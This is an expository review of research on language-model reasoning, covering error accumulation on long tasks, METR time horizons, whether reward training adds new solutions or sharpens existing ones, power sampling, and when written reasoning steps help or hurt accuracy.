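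The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones.

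If a model wrote that many lines without correcting any, it would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting them all right. The lowest error rate in the running-sum test was about one in 10,000 steps. But the model can rewrite a line that Lean rejects, so the finished proof can be correct however many mistakes the drafts contained.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 files of the proof through Lean's core checking program, which rejected none. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

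People still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer can only check the statement it receives. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A checker also can't tell whether a valid step is useful, so a model can write correct lines indefinitely without finding a proof. Most questions people ask have no such checker.

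### How long a task models can now complete

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has been doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

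This rules out the practical prediction that error accumulation would soon stop models from completing long tasks, but it doesn't show why the prediction failed. By the formula, a model that completes tasks 27 times as long at the same success rate must have 1/27 the rate of unrepaired errors, which it could achieve by making fewer mistakes or fixing more of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. On software tasks, though, a model can run its code and see what fails, so the growth isn't evidence that models can correct their mistakes without outside help.

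The formula also predicts that, with a constant error rate and no repair, the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5, as tdo (2025) relayed it in *tdko's Shortform*, was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The relayed METR figure was 25 minutes, which means GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate implies. The most likely reason is that some short tasks are hard for a model, which would produce this pattern with or without repair.

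The comparison is rough because the time a task takes a human is not a count of its steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

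Recent models still do worse on some tasks as the tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes, and scores fell as the scenes needed more stages. GPT-6 Astra's score on scenes with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on scenes with few stages. Its score fell much less when it used Codex CLI, a tool that lets a model run and revise code. Progress is also weaker where answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

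To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure errors and repairs separately. Success rates aren't enough because, as Serval points out, a constant error rate produces the same kind of declining curve as a rising one. On tasks where a program can check every step, they could record how often a reasoning model makes a new error when all earlier steps are correct, how often it makes one after an uncorrected mistake, and how often it repairs a mistake. They would need to insert errors into the trace while the model is still writing it, and compare the effects with those of correct lines of the same length.

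They would also need much longer tasks, because the permanent errors in the repair example make little difference over 100 steps but a very large difference over 5,000.

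## Whether training adds new solutions or makes existing ones more likely

A reasoning model usually starts as a base model that occasionally solves some hard problems. After training with rewards for correct answers, it solves many of them most of the time. The training may have taught the model solutions it could not have written before, or it may have raised the probability of solutions it already wrote occasionally. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening, and many think it accounts for most of the effect of reward training.

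The distinction between adding new solutions and making existing ones more likely only makes sense with some limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives practically every text a probability above zero, so with enough attempts a base model could write any solution. A model that produces a solution once in 100 attempts is clearly able to produce it already, but a model that would need 10³⁰ attempts isn't able to in any useful sense.

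### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer. They measured pass@k for values of k up to 1,024.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. One trained model lost an initial lead of nearly 30 points. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

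An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it no longer solves problem B, which the base model has a 92% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

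Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read traces by hand. They found at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 questions among the hardest in GSM8K, all of which the base model had solved only occasionally, and for five of six among the hardest AIME problems. The pattern was the same on programming tasks, where guessing hardly ever works because a program has to pass a set of tests.

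They also checked whether the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model. On two AIME problems, the base model predicted the tokens of the trained model's responses about as well as those of its own more predictable responses. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the sample is small and the measure averages predictability over all tokens. If a 500-token trace contained one decisive token with a probability of one in a million, that token would change the measure by less than 3%.

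By contrast, distillation (training a model on text from a stronger one) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. So pass@k can detect an expansion when there is one, and the small model could learn more than reward training had taught it.

Much of the difference comes from how reward training works. For each problem, developers typically sample eight answers and reinforce the correct ones. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight answers are wrong 92% of the time, leaving none to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems where a model most needs new ways of reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to such borderline problems, where a model can settle on a wrong approach before it samples one of its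 rare correct solutions.

### Gains that the average can hide

A model's pass@256 can fall even when training improves it on some problems, because its losses on other problems may be larger. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is what usually happens. Once a model solves a problem one time in eight, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model writes.

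Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A fair share of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

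The model may have been able to solve some of those newly solved problems before training. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and could well succeed in the next 256 without any training. A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing scores on whole benchmarks. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Because there were no correct answers to reinforce, these updates could only make wrong answers less likely. The correct solutions that then appeared were presumably possible before, but rare.

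They also built a practical method that gives most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for this method and for GRPO, a standard form of reward training.

| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| Standard reward training | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
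| Training weighted toward unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The new method avoids the usual losses, but the evidence that it goes beyond the base model is weak. Its ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems, and on two other benchmarks its pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the base model's.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to the pass@k metric. They count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning trace and the answer are correct. By this measure, a reward-trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

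They also prove that rewarding only the answer favors sound traces if those traces lead to the right answer more often. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. In the juggler example, where that average is 0.23, traces with the right number of golf balls score 0.72 above it and the others 0.18 below, so training makes the right number more common. But this only raises the probability of traces the model already writes, so the proof is as consistent with the sharpening claim as with any other. Rewards also don't always improve traces, since the maze networks' logs became less valid as their accuracy rose.

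The result partly conflicts with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found valid reasoning behind most of the base model's rare correct answers. Those checks covered only about 30 questions. Wen and colleagues covered many more by using an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, and they confirmed its reliability on a sample. The judge could still have graded a base model's untidy writing more harshly than a trained model's neater writing. We can conclude only that lucky guesses explain some of the crossover, and probably more of it on tests with short numerical answers.

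The early experiments may have stopped too soon. Wen and colleagues report other researchers' suggestion that training in a single subject for a limited number of steps ends before real exploration begins. They also mention one model whose pass@k improved for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. But longer training alone isn't enough. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, extra passes over the same problems lowered pass@256, so the variety of problems may matter more than the number of steps.

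Studies of the networks' internal activity haven't settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable effect early in reward training but did by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the final distribution of outputs but not how the network represents arithmetic errors. Both could be true, since a network may gain some features and keep others as they were. Even if a feature becomes active during training, that doesn't show that the trained model can write solutions the base model could not.

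### Raising whole texts to a power

If reward training only sharpens, then sharpening a base model directly, with no rewards at all, should bring similar gains. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this using the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete text to a power α greater than 1:

power P(text) = P(text)^α / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

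Lowering the temperature, a standard setting in language models, also sharpens the output. It raises the probability of each possible next token to a power and rescales before moving to the following token. Doing this at every token does not give the power distribution.

Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens, each either a or b, and α is 2:

| Text | Base model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
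|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The power distribution squares the probabilities of the three texts, which gives 0.194, 0.078 and 0.078, so ab gets 55% of the total. Low temperature first squares the probabilities of the first token alone, which are 0.44 for a and 0.56 for b. This gives 0.194 and 0.314, so the first token is a with probability 0.38. Low temperature has therefore reduced the probability of ab, the most probable text, from 0.44 to 0.38. This happens because b is the more probable first token, but only because two texts begin with it.

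*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two methods differ by exactly one factor per token. A token's factor is the sum of the probabilities of its possible continuations, each first raised to the power α. After a, the only continuation is b, so the factor is 1. After b, there are two equally likely continuations, so the factor is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Multiplying the low-temperature weights by these factors gives 0.194 for a and 0.157 for b, which brings the probability of a back to 0.55.

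The factor gives more weight to a token that leads to one likely continuation than to a token that leads to many unlikely ones. This could matter in mathematics, where a promising first step may leave the model with no clear way to continue.

### How the sampler works

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it is a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du therefore used Metropolis–Hastings, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities, so that Z cancels out. With α = 4, the procedure is as follows:

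1. The model writes 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The software picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, deletes everything from there on, and has the model write a new ending.
3. The software keeps the new text with the probability given below, and otherwise restores the old one.
4. After ten such revisions, the model adds another 192 tokens, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

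The probability of keeping the new text is the smaller of 1 and

(P(new) / P(old))^α × Q(old) / Q(new)

P is the base model's probability for the text, and Q is the chance that the procedure would propose a given ending. Dividing by Q(new) compensates for some endings being proposed more often than others. In the two-token example, suppose the model proposes endings at its normal temperature, so Q equals P. The expression then reduces to P(new)/P(old), so the procedure accepts a proposal to replace ab with ba 0.28/0.44, or 64%, of the time, and always accepts the reverse.

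No step checks whether the answer is right. The table gives the percentage correct for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reward training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy by 25 points, compared with 29 for reward training. This is good evidence that most of the gain from reward training comes from making existing solutions more likely. Power sampling also kept the variety that reward training loses. Its pass@k was higher than the reward-trained model's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

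Low temperature alone supplied 19 of those 25 points, so the look-ahead accounts for only about six. The base model's starting score is also low. Chen and colleagues measured 64.5% for the same model, using a lower temperature and accepting a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response. Some of the gain from reward training in such comparisons is neater output. The reward training used only mathematics problems, so the programming test favors power sampling. Reward training lowered the programming score of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%, which makes the reward-trained version a poor standard of comparison.

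Power sampling is expensive. Each revision rewrites about half of the text so far, so the procedure generates roughly

10 × length / (4 × 192)

times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For the average answer of 679 tokens, that is about nine times as many. For a reasoning model's trace of 10,000 tokens, the same settings would mean 130 times as many. Ji and colleagues cut the waiting time by more than a factor of ten by estimating the look-ahead factor from a few sampled continuations, with similar accuracy.

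### Whether the samplers reach their target

Metropolis–Hastings is guaranteed to reach the power distribution only if it runs long enough. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that existing samplers don't reach it with realistic amounts of computation. At higher powers, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler stopped exploring and behaved much like a procedure that accepts a new text only when it is more probable than the old one.

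A similar problem appeared with sequential Monte Carlo, a faster method that extends many partial texts at once, drops the unpromising ones and duplicates the rest. In one run with 64 texts, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

If the samplers mostly pick out probable texts, then simpler ways of doing that should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues compared several on MATH-500 (percentage correct):

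| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Likeliest of several samples, by total probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Likeliest of several samples, by average per token | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keeping the likeliest 4 of 16 texts every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
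| Training the model to match the power distribution | – | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Repeatedly keeping the most likely partial texts scored within about a point of sequential Monte Carlo for all three models. On GPQA-Diamond, keeping partial texts this way did worse than low-temperature sampling, but choosing the finished answer with the highest average likelihood per token did slightly better than sequential Monte Carlo for all three models.

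The last row of the table tests the power distribution more directly. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned each model to match that distribution, and the fine-tuned models came much closer to it than sampling did. The instruction-trained Qwen model got its best scores with this method, rising from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Phi-3.5-mini did worse than it had with sequential Monte Carlo. The base model has no score because it collapsed into overly short answers.

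The short answers follow from the definition of the power distribution. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token answer is about 38,000 times as probable as a 200-token one. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power increases that ratio to about 2 × 10¹⁸. Under the base model, individual short texts tend to be more probable, but there are vastly more long texts, which offsets the difference. The power distribution largely removes that balance.

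The original sampler also shortens answers by accident. Its software rewrites a text only up to the text's current end, so a revision can make an answer shorter but never longer, as Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*. The effect can't have dominated in Karan and Du's tests, where answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. Theodoropoulos and colleagues fixed the problem by always letting revisions extend to the full length. They also ran several samplers at different powers and swapped texts between them, so that the more varied texts from the weakly sharpened samplers could reach the others. This substantially improved accuracy.

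Better samplers may still be worth having. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, observed that a random cut usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, so the new ending repeats the same approach. They instead cut where the model suddenly becomes less certain about the next token, which is often where it chooses a method. In most settings, this beat picking the most likely of several finished samples while using about the same number of tokens. It is unclear whether it would also beat repeatedly selecting partial texts, the stronger of the simple methods in the table.

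### More correct traces and worse votes

A method that makes single answers better can make majority votes worse. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which the model reaches by three different solutions, and one popular wrong answer, which it reaches by a single solution. The rest of the probability goes to 54 unlikely solutions that all give different wrong answers. With α = 3:

| | Base model | Power distribution |
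|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (three solutions at 10% each) | 30% | 42% |
| Popular wrong answer (one solution at 16%) | 16% | 57% |
| Other wrong answers (54 solutions at 1% each) | 54% | 1% |

Sharpening makes a single sample more likely to be right, but it changes the majority vote from the correct answer to the wrong one. The power distribution reweights each solution separately, which puts an answer at a disadvantage when its probability is spread over several moderately likely solutions.

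In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this effect in real models. They sampled eight traces per problem and compared a plain vote with one that weighted the traces according to the power distribution with α = 4. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine model-benchmark combinations. In one representative case, the average share of probability on correct answers rose from 43% to 46%, but the correct answer went from 13 points ahead of the strongest wrong answer to 7 points behind it.

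The largest loss was for Nemotron-4B on olympiad mathematics, where accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. These figures come from reweighting eight ordinary traces, so fresh samples from the power distribution might give different results. With so few traces and such a large exponent, one trace can easily outweigh the other seven, which makes the vote little more than a choice of the most likely trace. However, weighting votes by probability also did much worse than plain voting in the 2022 work on self-consistency.

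Yang and colleagues reduced that loss to one point by using rank instead of raw probability to weight traces, and by limiting the advantage of the top-ranked ones. Their version beat a plain vote in only five of the nine cases, so its main benefit was reducing the loss.

### When likelihood is a guide to correctness

The power distribution has the same form as the reweighting formula for reward training, with the logarithm of a text's probability as the reward. Sampling from it therefore makes a single answer more likely to be correct when the model's more probable solutions are also more often correct. This seems to hold fairly well for Qwen models on competition mathematics, where even sampling at low temperature greatly improves accuracy.

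Likelihood is clearly a poor guide to correctness for Nemotron-4B on olympiad problems. The model's first trace was right 21.5% of the time, but the probability-weighted vote was right only 15.7% of the time, so its likeliest traces were apparently worse than random ones. Likelihood is also misleading when answers differ greatly in length, or when a model has learned a common mistake and writes it fluently. For similar reasons, raising the model's probabilities to a higher power helps only up to a point. Karan and Du got their highest MATH-500 accuracy at a power of 4, and going further toward the single most probable text did not help.

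A reward for correctness does not depend on likely solutions being correct. It can favor an unlikely solution over a likely one, provided the model samples the unlikely one during training.

### What would count as a new ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes testing whether a trained model solves problems that its base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. If it does, training is taken to have extended the range of problems the model can solve. But a model can pass this test through sharpening alone, which only makes already likely outputs more likely. Talwar and colleagues trained a model toward its original output distribution raised to a mild power of 1.5, with no information about which answers were correct, and its pass@k rose at large k. Training had moved probability away from nonsense and toward solutions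 that the model previously wrote too rarely to appear in the sampled attempts.

Making individual steps more reliable can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in 10 billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves it 35% of the time. The base model could already write every step, but no realistic number of samples would have produced the full solution. It seems reasonable to call this a new ability, even though training only made existing steps more likely. For the same reason, even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in 2026 can't show whether training adds new solutions or makes existing ones more likely.

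A more informative experiment would estimate how likely the base model was to write the trained model's correct solutions. Researchers can do this without sampling the base model billions of times. They can sample traces from the trained model, divide the base model's probability of each correct trace by the trained model's, count wrong traces as zero, and average the results. This average estimates the base model's chance of writing one of the correct traces that the trained model can write. When traces are long, a few can dominate the average and make the estimate noisy, so researchers would have to start with short solutions.

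Researchers should use problems with answers that are hard to guess, such as programs with hidden tests or proofs that a computer can check, and keep those problems out of the training. If they estimate that the base model had a one in 1,000 chance of writing a solution that the trained model often writes, that would support sharpening in the ordinary sense, while a chance of one in 10 billion would mean that training had made a practically unreachable solution common. They could then estimate the chance of each step in the same way to find out whether the model had combined steps it already knew or had learned one that the base model almost never wrote.

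## Which questions steps help with, and when they do harm

Whether written steps help depends heavily on the type of question. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a very large gain from them on multi-step arithmetic but a loss on film recommendations. Reward training and better sampling can make a model write good solutions more often, but that is of little use on questions where written steps don't help.

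### Mathematics, logic and the equals sign

In the broadest survey of these differences, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, across 1,218 experiments. Steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them.

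Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and almost none on common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. The equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, and it can't always be used to predict which questions steps will help with, because it sometimes appears only in the response.

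On 13 datasets about knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset still showed a significant gain. Nearly half of those were on MMLU and its harder successor, where the gains came mainly from mathematical questions. Another 16 were on two datasets with questions designed to need several steps, and the rest were spread across other datasets and models.

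These averages probably understate the gains, because most published comparisons ask for a direct answer but don't ensure that the model gives one. This is unlikely to explain the difference between subjects. When Ariel and colleagues asked for the answer alone, models wrote long replies to 43% of mathematics questions and 32% of logic and language questions, so correcting for this would probably raise the mathematics gains most. A more serious limitation is that the papers and models all predate reasoning models.

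Sprague and colleagues also examined which part of solving a problem benefits from written steps. They had models plan a solution to each mathematics or logic question by writing a short program or a set of formulas. Models that had to answer immediately after writing the plan usually missed most of the accuracy gain from written steps. They did much better when they worked through the plan in steps, and in most cases better still when ordinary software carried it out. Steps therefore seem to help mainly with carrying out a calculation, and less with deciding which calculation to do.

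### A direct comparison on three models

In 2026, Kurtulush ran a cleaner comparison on three non-reasoning models. Each answered 800 questions from each of four tests, plus all 164 programming problems in HumanEval. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The table gives the percentage correct, first for direct answers and then with steps.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
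|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The gains were 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics tests and 0 to 4.6 on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had registered predictions when only a few of the results were in. All three models showed the predicted gains in mathematics, but none showed the predicted harm on MMLU and ARC, where Kurtulush expected extra tokens to add noise.

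Kurtulush cut off the direct answers after 32 tokens (64 for MATH). This prevents long working fairly well, but a model can still begin to calculate in 32 tokens. The direct score will be too low if the software reads an unfinished calculation as the answer, and too high if the model finishes a short calculation in time. Neither effect could plausibly account for 60 points.

Contamination is a bigger problem for the small gains than for the large ones. MMLU and ARC are widely available online, and a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need steps to give it. For mathematics, Kurtulush repeated the test with new names and numbers in the GSM8K questions, and steps still added 60 to 65 points. The study has no such check for MMLU or ARC. Scores on ARC were also so high that steps could add little, but that can't fully explain the small gain on MMLU, where Qwen2.5-7B could have gained 26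 points and gained fewer than 5.

The study's classification of the tests is its weakest part. Kurtulush classified each test by kind of computation, using categories from the theory of serial depth. To check this, he had another language model classify individual questions. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the planned 0.7. The two classifications matched for 96% of GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of ARC questions.

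Counting the steps each problem requires avoids relying on those categories. On GSM8K problems that take one calculation, Qwen2.5-32B answered 54% correctly without written steps and 98% with them. On problems that take four to six calculations, the figures were 18% and 92%. The benefit of written steps also grew on MATH, where accuracy without them fell from 46% to 15% as the number of equations increased, while accuracy with them stayed between 83% and 88%. Longer problems may also be harder in other ways, but then accuracy with written steps would probably have fallen more.

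### The loss of 28.7 points on HumanEval

Intermediate steps lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on HumanEval from 74.4% to 45.7%, a result that Kurtulush describes as genuine but unexplained. Unlike the other comparisons, this one allowed direct answers of up to 256 tokens, because a program can't fit into 32. A program written line by line is also already a kind of trace, so the test compared writing code immediately with explaining it first.

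A small model might write a poor explanation and then follow it, which would be a real harm, as it is whenever a model conditions on a bad step. But the scoring could also be at fault. The software runs the longest block of code in the reply, and a reply with an explanation is more likely to contain several blocks, including examples and fragments, so the software may run the wrong one.

Two oddities make the scoring explanation more likely than it first appears. The 7-billion-parameter model beat the much larger model from the same family by 12 points when both wrote code directly. Also, in the study's breakdown by program depth, the larger model scores 28.6%, 17.7% and 0% in the groups that contain all but one of the problems. That averages to about 16%, but the main results report 62.2%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Reading the smaller model's failed programs could settle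 whether they carry out a mistaken plan or are the wrong piece of the reply. Until then, neither the smaller model's loss of 28.7 points nor the larger model's gain of 23.2 is good evidence about the effect of steps.

### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

Better evidence of harm comes from psychology. For example, people who describe a face in words can become worse at recognizing it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which deliberation makes people do worse. They expected written steps to hurt models too if people's difficulty comes from language or a preference for simple rules, but not if it comes from a limit that models don't share, such as a small working memory.

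They expected harm on three of the tasks:

- Letter strings: the model sees 15 strings that follow hidden rules and must say whether a new string follows them too. Guessing gives 50%.
- Faces: the model sees a photograph and must find the same person among five similar faces.
- Vehicles: the model must learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belongs to, with feedback after every guess. One feature gives the right group 80% of the time, and each vehicle also has a unique color.

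The table shows accuracy in percent for the first two tasks. For the vehicle task, it shows how many passes through the list the model needed, so a higher number is worse.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Faces | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Vehicles (passes) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

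Across all the models tested, steps made results worse in 16 of 17 comparisons, though some losses were small. On the letter strings, GPT-4o scored 23 points lower with steps than without. The study's most quoted figure, a loss of 36.3 points, is a less fair measure because it compares OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, with GPT-4o answering directly.

The proposed causes of the harm are that words describe faces and complicated letter patterns badly, and that explaining leads a model toward simple rules. The vehicle task supports the second cause quite directly. GPT-4o had the correct answers in its input whether or not it wrote steps. With steps, it got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. Without steps, it usually got all ten right by the second or third pass.

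Steps had mixed effects on the other three tasks, where Liu and colleagues expected no harm. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from 53% to 94% on one set of sentences, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 68%. They made no clear difference to accuracy on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water. When models had to choose the best of four apartments, steps generally helped the Claude models, but Llama 3.1 70B did far worse with them because it often failed to give an answer. The 2024 version of *Mind Your Step (by Step)* reported no negative effects on these tasks, but the published version (2025) more accurately describes the effects as mixed.

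### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

Reasoning models can write too much as well as too little. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find cases where models write too much and ran them on nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

In the simplest task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it has. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements, and to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. In its traces, the model kept returning to the irrelevant details and trying to use them. o3 was more stable on the probability version, but it had trouble when a trivial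 question looked like a famous puzzle. Adding distractions to such questions improved its accuracy, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer without examples, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Giving it a few examples of students with their grades mostly solved the problem.

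The third kind of task was a set of logic puzzles in which the model must work out facts such as who lives where and who does which job. The results were mixed when the researchers asked for a larger or smaller reasoning budget. But when they had each model answer the same puzzle five times and ranked the answers by length, the longer answers were clearly less accurate.

Only the first method tests whether longer reasoning causes errors. In the second, a trace may be long because the model got stuck, and a stuck model is more likely to be wrong whenever it stops. Longer traces can therefore be wrong more often even though the average potential stays level along a model's own traces, because the model is disproportionately likely to be stuck in those still running after 10,000 tokens. The same problem affects the fall from 70% to 30% that Gema and colleagues report for DeepSeek R1 on the fruit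 question with five distractions, which appeared when they ranked answers by length but not when they set the budget.

Claude Opus 4's drop in accuracy on the fruit question is the most convincing case of harm because it appeared under both methods. The case is also artificial, since Gema and colleagues were looking for tasks where steps do harm. They found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant facts in its questions.

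### Whether there is a best length

According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), many studies report that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning trace, peaks and then falls. One explanation is that shorter steps are easier to get right, but every step adds some chance of error.

Suppose a problem takes 12 operations, which a model can divide into any number of equal steps. The probability that a step covering m operations fails is 0.005 × m² + 0.02. The first term reflects the difficulty of doing several operations at once, and the second covers slips such as miscopying a number. For a stronger model, the first term is a quarter as large and the second is the same.

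| Written steps | Weaker model right | Stronger model right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 73% | 88.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 88.1% |
| 6 | 78% | 86% |
| 12 | 74% | 77% |

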